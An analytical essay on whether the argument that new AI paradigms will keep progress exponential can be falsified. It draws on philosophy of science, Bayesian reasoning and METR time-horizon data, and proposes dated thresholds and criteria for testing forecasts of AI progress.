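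But scientists rarely drop a good theory at the first contrary observation, as one of Runchey's own examples shows. Runchey praises Newton's theory for predicting Mercury's orbit so exactly that the facts could contradict it. The facts did contradict it, but astronomers kept the theory. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by calculating where an unknown planet must be, and observers found Neptune very close to that position. When he found in 1859 that Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, he proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with general relativity.

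The philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of science allows for such cases. In what he called a research programme, scientists protect a hard core of ideas by adjusting the assumptions around it when predictions fail. Lakatos thought this was legitimate as long as the adjustments led to new predictions and some of those predictions came true, as with Neptune. He called a programme degenerating if its adjustments only explained failures after the event.

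The core claim of the stacked S-curve argument is that new paradigms will keep progress going. Supporters can keep that claim while adjusting the list of paradigms, their dates and the measure of capability. If progress stalls, a supporter who names the next method, and says roughly when it will work and how much it will add, is making a testable prediction, as Le Verrier did when he used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to predict where Neptune would be found. Saying only that some method must be on its way is weaker than his later proposal of Vulcan, a planet inside Mercury's orbit that was never found, because astronomers at least knew where to look for it.

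### Why predictions count for more

A 2004 paper by Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober helps explain why it matters whether someone named a paradigm before or after it succeeded, even if the facts are the same. They argue that fitting a theory to known data, which philosophers call accommodation, risks overfitting. They compare a scientist who builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest with one who builds a theory from all the data. Both theories fit, but the second may fit only because the scientist adjusted it to match chance details. The first scientist's successful prediction is evidence against overfitting. If we can check for overfitting in some other way, prediction loses this advantage.

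A history of paradigms is easy to overfit, because someone who can add a paradigm wherever progress sped up can fit almost any rising record. Each logistic curve has three adjustable numbers (its ceiling, steepness and date), so five curves have 15, as many as there were models in the record that Ge and colleagues analysed.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a success is worth. For a hypothesis $H$ and an observation $E$,

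$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction, the Bayes factor, is the probability of the observation if $H$ is true divided by its probability if $H$ is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the factor is 1 and the observation gives no reason to become more or less confident in $H$.

Let $H$ be the claim that new paradigms arrive on schedule, and let $E$ be the arrival of one in the two years to the end of 2024. Suppose, generously, that $H$ made this certain, and that if $H$ is false, paradigms arrive at random at their earlier average rate. The value of the success then depends on what counts as a paradigm:

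| What counts as a paradigm | Earlier rate | Chance of one in two years if $H$ is false | Bayes factor | A 50% belief in $H$ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's landmarks | 2 in 14 years | 25% | 4.0 | 80% |
| A list twice as fine | 4 in 14 years | 44% | 2.3 | 70% |
| Any notable new method | 2 a year | 98% | 1.02 | 50% |

Under a loose definition, something will nearly always qualify, so the claim is harder to refute, but each success is weaker evidence for it. Under the strict list, reasoning models give the claim real support, but a long gap would count against it. Even then, 80% is too high for the predictive claim. The difficult case is a successor arriving after the old method has levelled off, and pretraining hadn't levelled off when reasoning models arrived in 2024.

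### Who saw reasoning models coming?

Noam Brown, who had built the first AI to beat top players at no-limit Texas hold 'em poker, argued for using more inference compute 19 months before o1. In a February 2023 podcast, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, he pointed out that researchers were scaling up training while the computation used for each answer stayed fixed. He expected "huge, huge gains" if somebody could find a truly general way to use more computation per answer, but he gave no date and didn't say that anyone would succeed.

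Brown later worked on o1 at OpenAI. Latent Space's interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* shows how hard even insiders found it to judge what was coming. Brown had been convinced that a reasoning paradigm would take a long time to work out, while Ilya Sutskever thought it might not be that hard. Other researchers at OpenAI agreed that pretraining needed an addition but debated what it should be. Many were interested in RL mainly because it might let models learn more from limited data, not because of inference compute. One person who left after OpenAI had discovered the new method, but before it announced o1, thought at the time that colleagues were overestimating its importance.

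Other researchers had begun to measure the possible gains. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it tools or having it produce several answers and choosing the best. They converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a 20-fold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

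We can put o1 on roughly the same scale. On Anthropic's capability scores, GPT-4.5 was 10 points above GPT-4o, and o1 was 15.5 points above it. If the 10 points took about ten times the training compute, then o1's gain was equivalent to using about 35 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues' estimate of the size was therefore about right, though a little low. But they were describing techniques that already existed, and none of their five categories was RL.

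In August 2024, about five weeks before o1 was released, Charlie Snell and colleagues published a more direct measurement. With extra inference compute, a small model could beat one 14 times larger on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, more pretraining worked better than more inference compute.

The prediction closest to o1 came in June 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) warned that pretraining on internet text would run out "without something new", and listed synthetic data, self-play and RL among the approaches companies were reportedly trying. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes another passage, on a "test-time compute overhang", in which Aschenbrenner considered what a model could do if it used millions of tokens to think, and suggested that a small amount of RL might teach it to plan and correct its own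 mistakes. He guessed that 10,000 times as much inference compute could be worth about as much as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He was specific about the method and the size of the gain, but on timing he said only that he expected large gains from such changes by 2027.

These predictions are easy to find now because o1 succeeded. A fair record would include every method that experts recommended in 2023 and 2024, including those that led nowhere. Narayanan and colleagues propose a systematic study of prominent insiders' predictions over ten years, which would give a success rate, something a few correct predictions can't provide.

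Forecasting sites give a less selective but much vaguer picture. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* notes that Metaculus's forecast date for strong general AI moved a year earlier, to mid-2031, when o3 appeared, but had been drifting between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023. The essay suggests forecasters may already have factored in more inference compute. They may also have been slow to react, since the date depends on much more than one method.

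Ayres thought that experts in older technologies could often see an opportunity coming but not predict when someone would succeed with it. That fits reasoning models well. Some people recognised this paradigm beforehand, but nobody on this list gave a date precise enough for a forecaster to rely on.

### Runchey's alternative

Runchey would prefer a model with failure built in, and borrows one that the physicist Didier Sornette uses to predict when financial bubbles will end. Applied to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, $H$, it is

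$$H(t) = A + B(t_c - t)^m + D(t_c - t)^m \cos\big(\omega \ln(t_c - t) + \phi\big)$$

Here $t_c$ is a critical date at which the pattern of growth must change. If $m$ is between 0 and 1, growth gets faster and faster as that date approaches, and the cosine adds speed-ups and pauses that come closer together. The forecast fails if the date passes without a change, $m$ falls outside that range, or the pauses don't appear. METR's exponential is the case $m = 1$ without the cosine.

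Runchey doesn't fit the model to data and accepts that METR's record is too short to estimate the model's seven adjustable numbers. On Hitchcock and Sober's account, a good fit to the existing data would also be weak evidence for the model, because it has so many adjustable numbers.

The formula is also more flexible than Runchey suggests. Without the cosine, the growth rate is $-Bm(t_c - t)^{m-1}$, where $B$ is negative. As the critical date approaches, this rate rises without limit if $m = 0.5$ and stays constant if $m = 1$. If $m = 1.5$, it falls to zero at $t_c$, which is a plateau, although Runchey reads this value as rapid growth without a coming transition. The formula can therefore fit an acceleration, an exponential or a stall. If nothing happens at the critical date, a forecaster can also refit the curve with a later date, just as METR can change its doubling time.

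So the forecaster has to make the commitment, whatever the formula. Runchey makes one by promising to set the hypothesis aside in writing if a competent person fits the model within twelve months and finds either $m$ outside the range or no significant pattern of pauses.

### Forecasts that took a risk

A stated doubling time is falsifiable whatever causes the growth. METR's original doubling time of seven months failed, because it gave a forecast for November 2026 that was about four times too low, an error that favours people who expect rapid progress. Forecasters then shortened the doubling time and kept the exponential, which is the habit Runchey criticises. This is reasonable if they treat the new rate as a new forecast that can also fail, but not if they count both rates as successes of the same prediction.

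Aschenbrenner also forecast an overall amount of progress, which Dubach summarizes as about five tenfold increases in "effective compute" between GPT-4 and 2027, enough for another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Dubach considers the approach unusually well calibrated. But effective compute combines hardware, better algorithms and other improvements, and nobody can measure it directly, so this forecast is harder to check than METR's.

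A successful forecast of either kind would still provide little evidence about S-curves. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, that will support every explanation of steady growth equally well, including a single paradigm that never levelled off and a steady stream of small improvements. The evidence would favour the stacked S-curve argument over the others only if it also showed that one method faded and another took over.

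An undated claim that a trend will end can't be falsified any more than an undated promise of a new paradigm can, because however long the trend lasts, it could still end later. Astral Codex Ten accepts the slogan that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", but points out that the bend need not come just when someone is analysing the trend. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) at least acknowledge that the date is an open question. Their essay *AI scaling myths* has the subtitle "Scaling will run out. The question is when." Ge and colleagues did give a date, and new models refuted their single S-curve within weeks. Their forecast was bad, but it was more useful than the slogan because it could be tested.

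The computer scientist Cal Newport also risked being wrong. In August 2025 he said in a radio interview carried by NSPR (2025) that making models bigger and training them longer "has stopped working across the board". In his New Yorker article, he wrote that if the more moderate critics were right, AI tools would improve steadily but gradually over the next few years. Over the following 15 months, METR's time horizon rose about 17-fold, although METR changed its tasks during that time, and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's best model fell from 0.876 to 0.761.

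Much of the improvement in pretraining came from better methods, so Newport could reply that his claim was about size and length of training. Gary Marcus had also told him that companies weren't finding the 2025 models much more useful, despite their higher benchmark scores. Sceptics could therefore dismiss the time horizon and ask about usefulness instead, changing the measure as easily as enthusiasts can.

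Dwarkesh Patel defends some changes of this kind. He writes that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that such work requires more than he had realised. He expects to revise his definition again by 2030. This is a sensible way to learn from a mistake, as long as he still counts the original prediction as wrong.

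Some of the best forecasts about what would follow o1 came from critics. In December 2024 Narayanan and colleagues expected quick gains from inference compute, mostly on problems with clear correct answers. They noted that reasoning models were still poor agents. On a test of reproducing the results of research papers, the best agent scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% with o1-mini. They thought this was partly because the models' RL training had not yet included feedback from running code or searching the web, and that adding it might let agents build complex, working apps. By spring 2026 METR found agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks.

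### Judging the two claims

The descriptive claim is about the past, so the missing date doesn't affect it. In its strict form, the claim is that reasoning took over because pretraining was levelling off. That is falsifiable, and the loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest it is false for 2024.

The looser form of the argument is that different methods drove progress at different times. How informative that is depends on what counts as a method. TIME's *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* quotes Ege Erdil of Epoch AI as saying that every tenfold increase in scale requires different innovations. If each of those innovations counted as a paradigm, the claim could hardly be false. But the distinction between reasoning models and other models could have turned out to be useless for prediction. In Epoch AI's tests on later data, giving each group its own trend line produced the best predictions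 on three of four measures, so this part of the history is probably not overfitted.

The predictive claim is unfalsifiable in its bare form. Alexander's version is better than most because he says a plateau should last only "a few months". But he also gives a median estimate of nine years for the wait until an advance as big as the transformer. Suppose "a few months" leaves a 5% chance of a plateau lasting more than two years. If progress had to wait for a transformer-sized advance, that chance would be 9/11, or 82%, under Lindy's law. Someone who held both estimates could call such a plateau a normal gap between curves, even though it is about 16 times as likely under the second as under the first. To make the claim testable, a supporter has to say beforehand which estimate applies.

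The argument is also easier to test if it names the method. Dwarkesh Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually and rival companies to soon copy whoever makes the first progress, and he thinks reaching human level may take another 5 to 10 years. We can check whether that happens, but he doesn't say how it would affect the overall rate of progress. A correct forecast would therefore show that the method had arrived, but not that it was enough to keep progress exponential.

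## What would count against it?

The predictive claim can fail once a supporter attaches a number and a date to it. The best models had a time horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, so there are two natural versions for November 2028:

| Version of the claim | Predicted horizon | Fails below |
|---|---|---|
| The recent rate continues (doubling every 3.6 months) | 4,100 hours | 430 hours |
| The long-run rate continues (doubling every 7 months) | 430 hours | 130 hours |

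Each version of the claim fails if horizons double only about half as often as it predicts. A 200-hour horizon would refute the version based on the recent rate but not the one based on the long-run rate. Supporters need to choose a version now, because once the result is known they could pick whichever one fits it.

### What to fix beforehand

A forecast based on METR's time horizon has to name the level of reliability, such as 50%, as well as the task suite and the method of analysis, which also affect the result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows this for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers this to 7 hours 11 minutes, a difference equal to almost three months of progress at the recent rate. More surprisingly, the horizon would have been only 9 hours if Opus 4.6 had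 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted success curve, and for a strong model the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

Any test of the argument also has to specify which models count. METR doesn't offer its chart as a complete record, and in May 2026 it had no published horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. If a chart shows only record-setting models, a plateau looks the same as a period without new releases, because models that set no record add no points. One of the datasets Epoch AI used avoids this by including the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.

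Horizons may also become too long for the available tasks to measure. METR's previous suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on it. By the same proportion, measuring a 430-hour horizon would require tasks of about 800 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work. If nobody can build such tasks, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the obvious second metric for the forecast. Its best scores have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so half the recent rate would be 14 points in two years. While both metrics still work, the recent-rate version should count as failed only if both fall short, because adding new tests to old ones could change either metric's trend.

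Two years is a sensible limit for a pause. The longest gap between record-setting models on METR's chart is about 22 months, from GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. Collecting enough data also takes about two years.

The definition of a new paradigm has to exclude routine improvements. A strict definition would require that developers can scale the method separately, and that switching it off in an otherwise identical model makes a measurable difference. Researchers can already do something like this for reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models on 43 benchmarks when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5's time horizon is about three minutes, and the time horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Testing the same models on the same tasks with reasoning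 allowed would show how much reasoning adds and whether that gain is still growing.

Finally, the forecast has to state which inputs it assumes will keep growing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. A reasonable condition is that this doubling time stays below 14 months. If computing power grows at less than half its present rate, a slowdown in capabilities would be weak evidence about paradigms.

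### How much data separates the two rates?

After six months, a forecast of doubling every 3.6 months is only 1.75 times as high as one of doubling every seven months.

Measurement errors are larger than that. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. A 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.93 doublings. Opus 4.6 is an extreme case because it was near the limit of what the suite could measure. METR says its intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, which gives a standard error of 0.51 doublings.

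Fitting a line through several models reduces the error. If each model's horizon has a standard error of $\sigma$ doublings and the models come out at times $t_i$, with an average of $\bar t$, the standard error of the growth rate is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

Suppose that horizons really double every 3.6 months and that METR tests one new model every two months. The estimated doubling time would then have these 95% ranges:

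| Length of record | Ratio between the two forecasts | Range with typical errors (0.51) | Range with errors like Opus 4.6's (0.93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.75 | 2.0 to 18 months | 1.5 months to no growth at all |
| 12 months | 3.1 | 2.7 to 5.5 months | 2.2 to 9.5 months |
| 18 months | 5.4 | 3.0 to 4.5 months | 2.6 to 5.6 months |
| 24 months | 9.4 | 3.2 to 4.2 months | 2.9 to 4.8 months |

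Six months of data can't rule out a seven-month doubling time in either case. A forecaster needs about 12 months of data with typical errors, or about 19 months with errors like Opus 4.6's, to have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart at the 5% significance level.

More frequent testing helps less than waiting. With a new model every two weeks and typical errors, six months would still be too short to tell the two forecasts apart, because they would differ so little by then.

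The formula treats the errors as independent, but all the models attempt the same tasks, so some errors cancel out in a comparison. Other errors remain because each new model's horizon depends on a different part of the suite. METR found that, on the public tasks, almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 came from a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks. A more varied suite would help, and METR's intervals can shrink. *How to game the METR plot* gives an early interval for Opus 4.5 of 1.8 to 20.4 hours, or 3.5 doublings. A later interval runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, which is less than two doublings.

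Changing the task suite partway through the test could ruin it. Suppose horizons double every seven months, METR tests seven models over a year, and new tasks make the last three horizons twice as long as the old tasks would have. The fitted doubling time would be four months, and the forecaster would wrongly conclude that the recent rate had continued. Any new suite should therefore be released with results for several models on both the old and new versions.

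Fits to real data are about as precise as those in the table. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results up to GPT-5.2, finds a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. It also fits four curve shapes to ability over time, and all four describe the existing data equally well. But an accelerating curve reaches month-long tasks around November 2027 and a steady exponential around September 2028, while a curve with a ceiling almost never reaches them. New data may therefore distinguish these shapes within two years.

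### Five criteria

Overall growth should decide whether the forecast fails, and the other criteria help explain why. If five independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would give a false alarm 23% of the time, so a sceptic who could choose among them afterwards could too easily claim that the forecast had failed.

| What to watch | Counts against the claim | Counts in favour |
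|---|---|---|
| Overall growth | The horizon is below the chosen threshold after two years | The horizon is near the prediction, and a new method supplied much of the growth |
| Wait for a successor | None arrives within three times the promised average wait | One arrives within the promised wait |
| Size of the steps | Two new paradigms in a row each add fewer than 11 points to the ECI | Each adds 22 points or more |
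| Range of tasks | Horizons on real jobs double less than half as often as on tests | Both grow at a similar rate |
| Candidates | The main method has levelled off for a year, and no candidate has a long scaling curve | A candidate has such a curve before the main method levels off |

The growth thresholds allow for measurement error. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, measurement error alone would push the estimated growth rate below half the true rate only about 2% of the time, even with errors as large as those for Opus 4.6.

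A two-year limit can also be wrong because chip density kept to its long-run trend despite pauses of at least three years. But three years is only 1.4 times the average doubling time for chips, while two years is 3.4 times METR's long-run doubling time, so a two-year pause in AI would be a much bigger departure from the trend. Progress could still resume afterwards, but the forecast would have failed because it specified a rate over a stated period.

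The wait for a successor should begin when the old method levels off, which needs a definition. One option is to say that a method has levelled off when the latest doubling of its computing power adds less than half as much capability as the best earlier doubling did. On a curve that is logistic in the logarithm of computing power, the gain from a small increase is proportional to $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of the ceiling already reached. It is greatest at $f = 0.5$ and falls to half its maximum when

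$$f(1-f) = \tfrac{1}{8}, \qquad f \approx 0.85$$

By this definition, the method has used up about 85% of its range. The shortfall should count only if it lasts a year, because better techniques can revive a method, as they did with pretraining in 2026.

If successors arrive at random after that, the chance of waiting longer than three times the average is about 5%. Someone who expects companies to find a successor in three months on average should give up that expectation after nine months without one. For an average of two years, the limit would be six years. Under Alexander's Lindy estimate, which has a median of nine years, the chance would take 171 years to fall to 5%, so the estimate can't serve as a test.

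Reasoning gave o3 a 22-point lead over GPT-4o, and the size of other steps is judged against that lead. A step that large keeps the index on its trend of 14 points a year for 19 months, but an 11-point step does so for only a little over nine. One small step could be bad luck, so the criterion requires two in a row. Each step should be measured at a fixed time after launch, such as a year, because a jump and a faster trend can look the same in a few early results, as dprkay's replotting of Anthropic's scores showed.

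If progress is confined to tasks that a computer can check, benchmark scores will keep improving while performance on real work lags behind. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months for two years and horizons on real jobs double every 7.2 months, the 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI will grow to more than 300-fold. The sample of jobs has to stay the same throughout. Such a widening would refute the claim that general progress stays exponential, but not a narrower claim about programming and mathematics.

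The last criterion can give a warning before growth slows. A scaling curve counts as long here if it covers at least a hundredfold increase in computing power, about the range of the charts OpenAI published for o1. Companies may keep such curves secret, but a supporter who wants credit for an unpublished candidate could deposit the curve with an outside evaluator and reveal it later.

### Failed succession or outside shock?

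AI progress could also slow because investors withdraw, chips become scarce or governments forbid larger training runs. The clearest way to distinguish these causes from the lack of a new paradigm is to measure progress at a fixed amount of computing power. If the money runs out while the methods still have room to improve, researchers should keep getting more from a training run of a given size. If a paradigm has levelled off without a successor, those gains should shrink even while total computing power keeps growing.

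This test is imperfect because researchers also need computing power for experiments, so a severe chip shortage would slow improvement at every scale. In that case the test would be inconclusive, and its two-year period should restart once supply recovers.

A loss of funding is harder to treat as an outside event, because investors may leave when they see that models have stopped improving. The stall would count against the claim if progress at a fixed scale slowed before the money left, but not if the money left because of a financial crisis that began elsewhere in the economy. A successor method that works but is too expensive to build should also count against the claim, because it doesn't continue the trend, just as the rocket-powered X-15 didn't continue the air speed record.

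If a government delays only the release of new models, a company's scores for its unreleased models can still show whether progress continues, and Anthropic has published such scores. If the law limits training itself, the forecast no longer applies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in its forecast.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" that depends on the cause of the speed-up as well as its size. As Cotra describes it, capabilities must be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI rather than from computing power or other inputs.

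That is a good structure, and a test of the predictive claim could reverse it by requiring half the earlier rate and a cause other than a shortage of inputs. But the word "plausibly" leaves room for disagreement. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. Anthropic redacted so much of METR's November assessment that the public can't check who is right.

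### Criteria already published

The most distinctive evidence for the model of financial bubbles that Runchey borrows from Didier Sornette would be pauses and speed-ups that come closer together as the critical date approaches. In Sornette's studies of crashes, the parameter $\omega$ is usually between 6 and 8. Each cycle then shortens the time left by a factor of

$$e^{2\pi/\omega} \approx 2.2 \text{ to } 2.9$$

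If each cycle were 2.5 times shorter than the one before and the critical date were two years away, the next three cycles would last about 14, 6 and 2 months. With a new model every two months, the third would contain one or two data points, each with an error of about half a doubling or more. METR's data could hardly confirm or refute this pattern.

The critical date currently has a similar problem. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the analyst's initial assumption. Runchey also interprets the critical date as the point when the time horizon stops being a meaningful measure, which could happen because long projects break down into shorter ones, regardless of what happens to paradigms. The model is therefore a better test of runaway growth than of paradigm succession.

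Forecasting questions are simpler and already fix a metric and a date. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited people to predict the year's benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and "uplift", or how much AI speeds up people's work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey in which experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted near-term progress on METR's time horizon.

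Questions like these test the rate of progress but provide little evidence about its cause. It would be more useful to ask whether, if the gains from reinforcement learning fall by half, another method with a published scaling curve will appear within a year. Forecasters would have to answer before they knew the method. The question would be void if the gains didn't fall that far.

Public bets could add a cost for being wrong. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) announced thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios and linked to a page of bets and bounties. Alexander also defends the stacked S-curve argument. Judges choose the winning scenarios before the events happen, so a prize rewards plausibility, whereas a bet depends on the outcome. A bet could use the thresholds of 130 and 430 hours, provided that both sides agree on what happens if METR changes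 its tasks or stops publishing.

The AI Futures Project's regular updates are more informative than any single bet because they record how the forecasts change and why. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, partly because of METR's new task suite and results from three new models.

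In the same update, Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement for the "automated coder" he is forecasting, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He cut the 80% time horizon he thought it would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a steady four-month doubling time, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. It may well have made the forecast more accurate, but if a requirement is lowered after new results come in, meeting it early is weaker evidence that the original forecast was right.

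By August the group had also changed its methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift. For uplift, they extrapolate $u - 1$, where $u$ is how many times as fast engineers work with AI, so the value is zero when AI gives no help. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but for a long-term test they would need to keep publishing the old method's forecast beside the new one.

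The group changed its forecasts again in November. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, all of the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. This forecast has a clear date, but the milestone is reached when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than work without AI. No company is likely to face exactly that choice, so someone will have to judge whether the milestone has been reached.

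The group's review of its old predictions is its best model for a test. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each quantitative prediction with the result and calculated a pace of progress, where 1 means exactly on schedule. They estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, and later revised this to about 75% with more data. The score depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The same score would work well for a forecast about paradigms, and fixing the averaging method beforehand would prevent anyone from choosing it after seeing the results.

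### What would count against a plateau?

People who expect progress to level off should accept the same terms. If they name a ceiling, their forecast fails once the entire confidence interval for a model's time horizon lies above it, as happened in early 2026 with the predicted ceiling of under four hours. If they name only a date, their forecast fails when growth continues at the long-run rate for two years after that date. A sceptic who expects a plateau to begin by the end of 2026 should concede if the time horizon is still doubling every seven months or faster at the end of 2028.

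There is already some evidence against an early plateau. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, though much of the evidence behind that finding is secret.

Evidence against a plateau isn't always evidence for succession. The difference depends on what has happened to the existing methods:

| | Existing methods still improve with scale | Existing methods have levelled off |
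|---|---|---|
| Overall growth continues | Counts against a plateau but doesn't test succession | Counts for succession |
| Overall growth slows | Suggests a shortage of inputs or a fault in the metric | Counts against succession |

Most of the record since 2019, including the arrival of reasoning models, belongs in the top left. A single case in the top right would refute the claim that successors never arrive in time. One exception wouldn't refute the weaker claim that they usually arrive late, but anyone making that claim should say beforehand how many exceptions would.
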